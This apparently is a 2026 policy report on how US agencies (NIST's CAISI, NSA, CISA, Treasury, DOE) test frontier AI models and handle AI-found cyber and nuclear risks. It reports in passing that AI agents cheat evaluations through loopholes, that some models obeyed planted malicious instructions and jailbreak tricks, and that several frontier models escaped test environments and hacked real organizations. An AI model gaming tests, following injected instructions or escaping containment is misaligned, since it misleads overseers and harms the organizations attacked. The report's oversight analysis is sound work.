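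The center's current official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, reflects President Trump's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The center signed its agreements with developers under its previous name, CAISI.

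The 2025 renaming mattered more, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the center's tasks at the same time. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists six tasks. CAISI is industry's main contact in government for AI testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, compares American models with those of adversaries, develops testing methods with other agencies, and helps write guidelines and international standards.

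Neither the center nor NIST is a regulator, and companies can choose whether to follow NIST's AI guidance. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

### How an evaluation works

CAISI needs an agreement with the developer to test an unreleased model. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The government did not disclose the details, according to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*,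 so outsiders can't tell how long CAISI gets with each model or whether a developer can veto publication.

The developer then provides the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure capabilities and safeguards separately. Suppose the ordinary version of a model gives useful answers to 5 of 100 dangerous questions, and the version without safeguards gives useful answers to 80. Evaluators can use the first result to judge how well the safeguards work and the second to judge how much dangerous help the model could give someone who got around them. CAISI can also test a model after its release. Some of the models it has evaluated were still unreleased in May 2026.

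CAISI's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not among the mandate's examples, although the AI Action Plan put CAISI in the lead there too. The center also has to check that a model's score reflects its ability, because undetected cheating makes a model seem more capable than it is. It has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, for instance by finding a loophole that lets them pass a task without doing it.

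Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so a weapons scientist at a national laboratory could check answers that CAISI's staff aren't cleared to judge.

Developers can use the results for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", such as training the model to refuse a type of request or adding a filter that catches it. Officials use them to understand what the newest models can do. No public rule requires anything further. If CAISI found, a week before launch, that a model gave novices real help in making a toxin, it could tell the company and alert other agencies, but the company would still decide whether to launch.

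CAISI can download and test open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, without asking anyone. This helps it study Chinese models, since Chinese developers have no agreement with CAISI and several of them publish their weights. But these models are already public when testing starts, so if CAISI finds a worrying problem, the developer can no longer fix it in every copy.

### What the published evaluations measured

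In December 2024 the center and its British counterpart published their joint test of OpenAI's o1, conducted before the model's release. The American team tested o1 on 40 publicly available hacking challenges. The model solved 18 (45%), while the best of the older models tested solved 14. The comparison is useful because it measures what a new model adds to the tools attackers already have. But the test is narrow, since a challenge with a known solution is simpler than a real network.

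CAISI's best-known evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. AI agents running on that model were also about 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

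The 12-fold difference matters a lot to a business that wants an agent to read its email. The gap in refusals is less useful for judging the risk from determined attackers, who can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including American ones.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI combined the results of nine widely used public benchmarks with those of PortBench, an internal test in which models translate command-line tools from one programming language to another. The public benchmarks covered cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. The combined result is good for judging how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, but it is less informative about danger, because a model with a mediocre average could still be excellent at hacking, and four of the five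 subjects aren't security risks in themselves.

CAISI's recent published evaluations have mostly dealt with Chinese models and the competition with China. They include its later assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Its tests of unreleased American models are the ones that could still affect a launch, but the government and the developers have mostly kept those tests private.

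### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI leads the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that lends it evaluators. The founding members in November 2024 were:

- Commerce, through NIST's testing center, as chair
- the Defense Department, including NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- DOE and ten of its national laboratories
- DHS, including CISA
- HHS, through the National Institutes of Health (NIH)

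The ten laboratories are the three that work on nuclear weapons and Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. A member's contribution can be quite small. Pacific Northwest named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja described the job as evaluating models before deployment and helping determine whether people could use them for harmful activities.

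NIST has not named the agencies that joined later. The total of more than ten by May 2026 reflects real growth, because the founding list, excluding the laboratories, has only nine members even when every department, office and agency is counted separately.

The taskforce's members planned to develop new benchmarks, assess national-security risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. Their work would cover critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as hacking and CBRN weapons. Little has been published about what they have done. NIST says that evaluators from across the government regularly give feedback through the taskforce and may participate in CAISI's evaluations. It has not disclosed which agencies tested which models, what benchmarks they used or what they found.

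NIST's wording suggests that CAISI runs the evaluations and other agencies contribute when they have something to offer, which is a looser arrangement than a standing team of testers. Some coverage makes the taskforce sound more powerful than the evidence supports. In May 2026, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described it as a new rapid-response body that would evaluate models before deployment, although it was already eighteen months old.

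The taskforce's legal basis has also weakened. NIST presented the group as carrying out NSM-25, which Trump has since rescinded. The AI Action Plan still gives officials a reason to keep meeting, but an agency could now recall its two experts without breaking a presidential instruction, and the latest public membership figure is from a month before the rescission.

Agencies also work with CAISI outside the taskforce. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, signed an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations that help GSA choose which models to procure for USAi, its AI service for federal agencies.

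### DualChem, a test for other agencies to use

On October 28, 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that came from a February 2025 joint research agreement between Scale and the center. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company brought experience in building evaluations and the government brought knowledge of the risks. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

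DualChem's 600 questions are deliberately ambiguous, whereas older benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize and refuse. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis and the handling of information, and a chemist could use the answers to make a useful material or a harmful one. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale keeps the data private because models tend to do better on questions that were in their training data.

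Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models also rated the severity of questions quite differently from the experts. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered it.

Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, found that last result the most surprising. The models were no more likely to answer when the benefit was high and the risk low than in the opposite case, though a sensible model would be. This is probably the most useful finding for an agency, because a developer could fix the problem.

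The accuracy figures are harder to use because a score of 67% doesn't mean much without a score for human chemists on the same questions, and it doesn't show how much a novice would gain. Sehwag said the team wanted to study uplift for novices, but measuring that directly would take an uplift study. The center's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), is about such studies.

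An agency without its own AI evaluators could run DualChem on a new model and compare its score with those of the 30 models Scale has already tested. Fenkell said that Scale could build similar tests for any subject the government cared about, to give it "a true governmentwide testing capacity". Scale sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. But buying or sharing a ready-made test is much cheaper than having each department develop its own. Officials with the right expertise would still have to decide which scores are worrying.

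### Money, staff and leadership

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. Recent accounts call the center tiny without giving a head count, but its budget roughly limits how many people it can employ. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors. NIST is also less able to lend it staff now. The agency had shed more than 700 positions in about a year by early 2026, according to CyberScoop (2026).

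The center's leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and was out within days. The White House had realized that Burns used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over a week after that report and resigned in July, three months into the job, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman has been acting head since then while also serving as director of NIST. The Senate had confirmed Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, to run NIST only shortly before.

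The Burns episode shows how hard the job is to fill. Most people who can evaluate frontier models learned to do it at a company that builds them. The government has good reasons to worry about a tester's loyalty to a former employer, but if past work at a leading lab disqualifies candidates, the center will have very few qualified ones.

### What has changed since June 2026

Executive Order 14409 reduced NIST to a consulting role on the classified cyber benchmark, but it did not cancel CAISI's agreements with developers. The center has kept working on testing methods, and in October it joined CISA and NSA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the practices are meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, the kind developers often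 lend to CAISI.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing results on how safely certain systems performed. The center did release its practices in October and a draft on uplift in November, so ABC News's statement that it has stopped publishing its research is a bit too broad. The DualChem results are also public, but Scale published them. The public can still learn how the government thinks models should be tested, but much less about how particular models performed.

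There is little public evidence that CAISI's own evaluations have moved to NSA or the national laboratories. NSA's benchmark is a new task that overlaps with CAISI's earlier work on hacking, so NSA has probably taken on some work that CAISI might have done. But the agreements already allowed classified testing before the order, and a test inside a classified facility would leave no public record. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still described CAISI as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

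Control has shifted toward the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both to help manage the center about six months earlier, before the order. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the plan. By November, two former officials were saying that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

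NIST has also started evaluating AI outside CAISI. In July, a different division launched a program that grades models on data their developers have never seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the program as covering performance in select areas. NIST, a small agency, now has two groups building AI tests, though the new program is not a national-security program.

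### Whether a standards body should do the testing

The best reason to have NIST test models is that companies have little to fear from it. They take a serious commercial and legal risk when they hand the government an unreleased model without safeguards, and they can accept that risk more easily when the tester can't fine them. Lutnick pitched the center to industry as "a place to go" to find out whether somebody had checked a model, according to ETCentric. The center has done more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that the pitch works.

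But they don't show that the testing changes much. A company gives up very little by agreeing to a test whose results it can ignore, and the government has published no example of a bad CAISI result delaying a launch, though it may have happened privately. Developers would probably be less candid with a regulator, but a regulator could act on what it learned.

NIST is also a civilian agency. NSA protects government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a software flaw that a model discovers. CAISI has no such reason for secrecy. It can work openly with universities, companies and foreign testers, and it can publish its work so that outsiders can catch mistakes in its methods. These advantages matter less while its reports stay private, but they could return quickly if officials decided to publish.

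Keeping the center independent is a harder problem. Critics told ABC News that reporting to the White House could politicize the center's findings, or lead officials to soften them to please the industry. Others replied that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may well be true, but the center's tests are useful mainly if people believe the results, and more money won't help much if companies and the public suspect that political staff have changed them.

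The first argument against NIST is that an organization with $10 million can't test every important model for every threat, especially when developers release new ones every few weeks. The reply is that Congress can fix this cheaply, and OpenAI has itself asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Borrowing experts through TRAINS also helps, although they have other jobs.

CAISI's lack of enforcement power matters less than whether someone with authority has to look at its results. Crime laboratories don't make arrests either, and most people would trust them less if they did. Since NSM-25 ended, no public rule has specified who must look at a biological or chemical finding. Naming an official who must respond to CAISI's reports would be a simpler solution than giving CAISI the power to fine companies.

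The center's most serious weakness is that it depends on companies' goodwill. The five companies with announced agreements include most of the leading American developers, but not Meta, and any of the five could stop cooperating if a test threatened an important launch. Companies do have their own reasons to take part, since a government test reassures customers and may help in court if something goes wrong. Those reasons are strongest for a developer that expects to pass. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has more to lose from a test, even though that is the model the government most needs to examine.

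*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* opposes all government-designed tests, arguing that the market would produce better ones and that required testing would slow American companies down. The second objection doesn't apply to a voluntary system. DualChem partly answers the first, since a private company, Scale, built it. But the market alone might not be enough, because Scale picked chemistry at the government's request, and developers have no obvious commercial reason to pay for a test that might show their own products to be dangerous.

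## How do the NSA, CISA and Treasury share the work on cyber threats?

NSA judges which AI models are unusually good at hacking, CISA tells civilian agencies which security flaws to patch first, and Treasury manages a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. This cyber work is the most developed part of the federal response to frontier AI, and officials set up most of it within about ten weeks of Executive Order 14409. But none of the three agencies can order an American developer to hold back a model, and CISA has lost about a third of its staff.

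### Why hacking came first

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A flaw might be a program's failure to check how much text someone types into a box. An exploit would be working code that uses this mistake to take over the machine, and writing one used to take a specialist. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

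Hackers can now use AI to build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), so defenders have less time to respond. The security firm Mandiant said in March that exploits were already appearing an average of seven days before the patches.

Treasury got involved because it is responsible for the banking sector's security. Before the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about their models' security, according to Horizon. Bessent called Mythos's abilities a "step function change" and reportedly pushed for faster action on other infrastructure as well as banks. Large banks were also among the first companies to use the model. Treasury had an influential secretary and a worried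 banking industry, but not much technical staff. In June it was still unclear which of its offices would do the new work. A likely candidate was the Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection, which shares threat information with banks and coordinates the response to incidents.

### NSA measures and designates

NSA's AI Security Center is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense contractors, other companies and federal agencies. Horizon reports that the AI center works with NIST's testing center on evaluations. The AI center also lends experts to a project on running commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified systems. Executive Order 14409 gives its tasks to the NSA Director without naming the AI center, but the center's staff are the obvious people to do the testing.

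Keeping the benchmark for covered frontier models classified prevents developers from training a model on the questions, even by accident, and lets testers include unpatched flaws.

Because the test questions are secret, a developer that thinks NSA has overrated its model can't argue that a question was unfair. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that under the order developers get results only "as appropriate", and that it defines no standard for designation and sets no deadline for the government to respond. These problems don't matter very much while a designation leads only to a voluntary process, but they would matter a lot if Congress or another agency attached legal duties to it.

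The NSA wants to see more models than the order guarantees. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director wanted access to all models but did not say which companies had joined the testing program. Wanting access to all of them is sensible, because nobody can know that a model is below the threshold without testing it. But under the order, the developer chooses whether to ask for a test.

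In practice, the NSA may already have more influence than the order gives it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down.

### Whether a spy agency can judge hacking tools fairly

General Joshua Rudd directs the NSA and commands US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace. He is responsible for breaking into foreign systems, securing classified American networks and deciding which commercial AI models have dangerous hacking capabilities. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models.

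Suppose a model under test finds an unknown security flaw in a popular email program. NSA could tell the vendor, which would protect everyone who uses the program, including millions of Americans, or keep quiet and possibly gain a way to read foreign officials' email. NSA also has something to gain when a model is designated as covered, because the government may get to use it early. A Director who wanted more hacking tools would therefore have a reason to favor a low threshold for designation.

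The order's Federal Register text makes the government's access to a developer's model subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, so an agreement could forbid NSA to use the model for its own operations. But the order doesn't specify those requirements. The government also has the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to tell a vendor about a previously unknown flaw. Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security all take part under the White House's 2017 charter. But the charter has exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with outside partners, and these might apply to a flaw found with a developer's unreleased model.

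Supporters of NSA's role mostly point to its expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models. That is too strong, given the evaluations that NIST's center has completed. But probably no other agency has as much experience of real hacking, and people who have never broken into a defended network will find it harder to judge whether a model could do so.

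NSA's conflict of interest is a serious problem for handling the flaws that testing finds. It is a smaller problem for reporting test scores, because an agency that wants to keep a flaw in an email program secret gains little by misreporting how many exercises a model completed. A reasonable safeguard would be for someone outside NSA to check both the scores and what happens to the flaws. CISA is the natural choice because it helps build the benchmark and the Director must consult it before designating a model. CISA would need enough qualified staff to challenge NSA on technical grounds.

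### CISA orders agencies to patch and advises everyone else

On June 10, CISA used its power over civilian agencies to issue Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026). This was eight days into the 30 days allowed by Executive Order 14409, so CISA's staff had probably started drafting the directive before the order was issued.

The directive tells agencies how to choose which flaws to fix first. CyberScoop lists the features that make a flaw urgent:

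- the affected machine is exposed to the public internet
- attackers are already exploiting the flaw
- an attacker could automate the whole exploit
- the exploit would give the attacker control of the system

Agencies would therefore first patch a flaw in a public benefits website that criminals are already attacking automatically, while a flaw in an office computer with no internet connection could wait. Agencies also have to label every machine that can be reached from the public internet and confirm their internet addresses each quarter. In some cases they must check whether an intruder got in before they applied the patch, since patching doesn't remove anyone already inside.

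The directive explicitly lets agencies defer lower-risk fixes. This is sensible when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has called for "ruthless prioritization". But attackers sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious break-in, and AI may make that easier.

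CISA can't impose any of this on private companies, but Andersen strongly encouraged "all partners" to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy. The agency coordinates risk assessments and gives security advice for the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, which include energy, water, health care and finance. Its National Risk Management Center leads its work on how AI could endanger infrastructure, and a separate initiative works with the leading AI companies on defense.

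The order also called for getting AI-based defensive tools to small operators, but Directive 26-04 does nothing toward this. A small water utility may have one person looking after its computers, and that person needs someone to call for help more than additional written guidance.

### What CISA's staff losses mean for its work

By June 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. It was on its third acting director and had not recently had a Senate-confirmed one. Andersen was still acting director in August. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, an AI coding security company, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships. The administration had ended one important channel for working with industry and frozen many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators.

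These losses hurt some tasks much more than others. A small team can draft a directive, which helps explain why CISA met that deadline easily. Helping thousands of hospitals and utilities takes many people who know the operators and answer their questions. The benchmark needs a few people with very rare skills, who can earn far more at an AI company.

The lack of a confirmed director probably matters too, because an acting director can sign a directive but will find it harder to win an argument with the Treasury Secretary or the general in charge of NSA. The order offers some help with staffing by directing the Office of Personnel Management to expand cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, a program that places technologists in federal jobs. Those jobs are temporary, so they suit building the benchmark better than restoring relationships that took years to form.

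### How Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to work

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cites the 2021 attacks on a flaw in Log4j as an example of the coordination that a widespread flaw can require. Log4j is a free logging tool used in much commercial software. Few companies had recorded that they used it, and the cleanup took months.

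Officials described the process to reporters, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* and Cybersecurity Dive supply most of the details. A flaw should pass through these steps:

1. **Discovery.** Participants scan software with AI models, including Mythos. Gold Eagle coordinates them so that they don't all scan the same code.
2. **Intake.** The finder reports the flaw through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
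3. **Validation.** Automated tools and AI remove duplicates and help check that the flaw is real.
4. **Priority.** Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most dangerous.
5. **Repair.** The institute's coordination center can contact the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and they fix it.
6. **Distribution.** Gold Eagle gets the patch or other advice to the organizations that use the software.

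Nobody in this chain is required to act. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the clearinghouse coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them. It also covers only participants. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to the software's maintainers. She thought a more realistic gain would be stopping government agencies from repeating each other's scans.

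The last two steps are the most promising. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, said users of Mythos and similar models had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones, so they need less help with validation. Many still need help deciding what to patch. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting, and it can advise a power plant that can't easily update an old control system on how to limit the danger.

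### Who takes part, and whether it is running

Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA, the rest of DHS and the Department of War. SC Media reported in July that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. By September, lawyers at Wiley Rein described Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

The White House said its partners include open-source software groups and infrastructure companies, but did not name them. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it is involved. SC Media expected Anthropic to join.

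Gold Eagle is at least partly running. Officials said on launch day that it was already taking in and validating reports, but that they were still building a way to send them out without leaks. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* later noted that the system was not yet open to the public. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear how much value the program would create. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, such as how long patches take now, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the program helped.

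One doubt is whether there is enough capacity to review reports of flaws. Moussouris said that the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon couldn't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. A long wait would be dangerous because a database full of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for hackers.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, reported in November that hackers had attacked the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. That bureau doesn't run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which receives its reports through a Carnegie Mellon platform, so the hack is weak evidence about Gold Eagle's security. But it may make banks less willing to tell Treasury about flaws in their software.

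Banks also have a legal reason to hesitate before reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information, but as of early September it was due to expire at the end of that month. A White House official told The Record that without renewal the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". Even with the law in force, companies may want a lawyer to confirm that it covers everything they would share.

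### Whether Gold Eagle duplicates CISA's work

CISA was already using VINCE to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws long before Gold Eagle. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* called the new system "CISA with some extra bits". Stamos argues that Congress gave the coordinating role to CISA and that there is "no reason to recreate any of this". Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at DHS, also saw no clear need for a separate clearinghouse when the government could put more resources into the existing channels.

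Several private groups are doing similar work. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with its subsidiary Red Hat all launched coordination projects in 2026.

CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements these efforts. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* explains that Gold Eagle works inside VINCE and speeds up the first sorting of reports. People who find flaws in the traditional way still report them to VINCE. Lorenc didn't expect Gold Eagle to be the first place people report flaws, but thought it would be useful for flaws that need national coordination. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop that existing channels could probably handle some AI threats, but that policymakers still had a lot to learn about what makes these threats different.

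The shared platform is a good answer to the charge of technical duplication, but if the clearinghouse runs on CISA's main disclosure tool and helps CISA sort its reports, it is hard to see why Treasury should manage it. Moussouris says Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships for this work, while researchers and vendors have trusted the Carnegie Mellon center for decades. The best case for Treasury is that banks were early users of Mythos and Bessent had the influence to get the project started, which are good reasons for Treasury to launch a clearinghouse but not to run it indefinitely.

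Gold Eagle may compete with CISA for the few people who can do the work, because Treasury has made no specific budget request for it. Duplication would be a minor problem if Gold Eagle brought new money and analysts.

### Which deadlines the agencies met

The 30-day and 60-day deadlines in Executive Order 14409 fell on July 2 and August 1. A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary testing framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

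| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA directives and guidance | July 2 | Directive for civilian agencies issued June 10; help for small operators not publicly confirmed |
| Treasury clearinghouse | July 2 | Announced July 14, 12 days late |
| Action to defend military and other national security systems | July 2 | Not publicly confirmed |
| White House budget office's search for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | July 2 | Not publicly confirmed |
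| Voluntary framework for developers | August 1 | Met, according to a White House official |
| Classified benchmark | August 1 | Not publicly confirmed |
| Expanded cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force | August 1 | Not publicly confirmed |

Treasury might dispute being marked late, because the order told it to "form" a clearinghouse and officials described Gold Eagle as already operating when they announced it. In any case, a 12-day delay is trivial. The unconfirmed items are harder to judge because several produce little public evidence. For example, the military had to take "appropriate and expeditious action", which could cover almost any step.

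### The October guidance on AI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. In October, CISA, NSA and NIST's testing center responded by jointly publishing voluntary practices for developers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments.

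The agencies ask developers to secure their test environments, monitor them properly and decide in advance when to shut a test down. They recommend more outside checks and want senior executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. The president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told Congress that month that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because people couldn't read so much data.

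The guidance is a good example of agencies combining what they know. NSA understands how intruders behave, CISA deals with their victims, and NIST's center has studied how AI agents cheat in tests. Four months after the executive order reduced NIST's role, NSA and CISA still brought in its center on an AI testing problem. Treasury was not a co-author, which makes sense because the subject had little to do with banks.

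None of the three agencies could make the advice compulsory, even though the models had already broken into other companies' systems.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so NIST has published replacement standards. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November and early December, AI-assisted research raised questions about both the old and new encryption.

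On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the replacements, including a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. On December 3 NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, also found that the attack did not break the standards, although it expected the attack to improve.

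The concern about current encryption came from separate, unpublished work. VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling NSA and NIST's center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In early December, sooner than the companies had expected, NSA publicly urged a faster switch to the new encryption standards and issued guidelines for the switch. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They added that there was no immediate threat and that the new standards were unaffected.

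NSA's advice depended on NIST's. It is hard to persuade a bank to spend years replacing its encryption if the bank has just read that AI found an attack on the mathematics behind the replacement. NIST was the right agency to answer that worry because it wrote the standards and could discuss published research openly. NSA could assess the secret findings and judge how urgent the change was.

According to VandeHei, the administration also asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency pushed back on the story on December 8, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that it did not say whether it had asked for a pause. NSA could have asked for a pause in one narrow field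 without believing that it was slowing AI in general. It has no legal power to order a pause, but a company that wants government contracts and smooth reviews of its next model may find such a request hard to refuse.

The episode is also some evidence about NSA's conflict of interest. NSA breaks codes, yet when it learned of possible weaknesses in widely used encryption, it told the public to replace it. That counts in NSA's favor, but not decisively, because several companies already knew and China might have found the same weaknesses. NSA would face a harder choice over a flaw it believed nobody else could find.

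Replacing the encryption is a much bigger job than issuing the warning. Binding directives can speed up the change on government networks, but most banks, hospitals and utilities will have to find and replace the old encryption themselves, and many will turn to CISA for help.

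## What is the Energy Department's part in nuclear and radiological risks?

The Department of Energy (DOE) holds the expertise, the secrets and the legal power over nuclear weapons, whereas three agencies share the work on hacking. DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's warheads and began testing commercial AI models for nuclear risk in April 2024. NNSA also helped the developer Anthropic build a tool that spots worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. DOE no longer has a published order to do this AI work, because President Trump rescinded President Biden's order.

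### Why a company can't fully test its own model

An official has to decide to classify most government secrets, but not Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear-weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act's definition, which *Restricted Data* on Kris Yotam's wiki reproduces, covers "all data" about three subjects: designing, making or using atomic weapons; producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and using that material to produce energy. It excludes only information the government has removed from the category. On the usual reading, a new fact about bomb design is therefore secret from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it.

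This doctrine, known as "born secret", dates to 1946, when Congress extended the Manhattan Project's rigid controls into peacetime, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*. *Born secret* on Kris Yotam's wiki notes that DOE itself has called the doctrine controversial, since it can make discussing already public information a crime.

If a company asks its own model a hard question about warhead design and the model answers correctly, the answer is arguably Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen, even if the model learned only from public websites. The company won't know this has happened, because it doesn't know the right answer. It can't ask DOE to check, since an official who confirmed the answer would be revealing a secret, and it can't write its own answer key without working out how to design a nuclear weapon.

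Only NNSA and its weapons laboratories can lawfully check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against the correct, classified ones. A company can still test whether its model refuses obvious requests, or how well it answers questions on the physics in university textbooks.

Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, fit the definition less well. Much of the relevant information is about ordinary radioactive sources in hospitals and factories, and isn't secret. A developer could therefore do more of the testing for radiological risks itself, and the case for DOE doing it depends more on expertise than on law.

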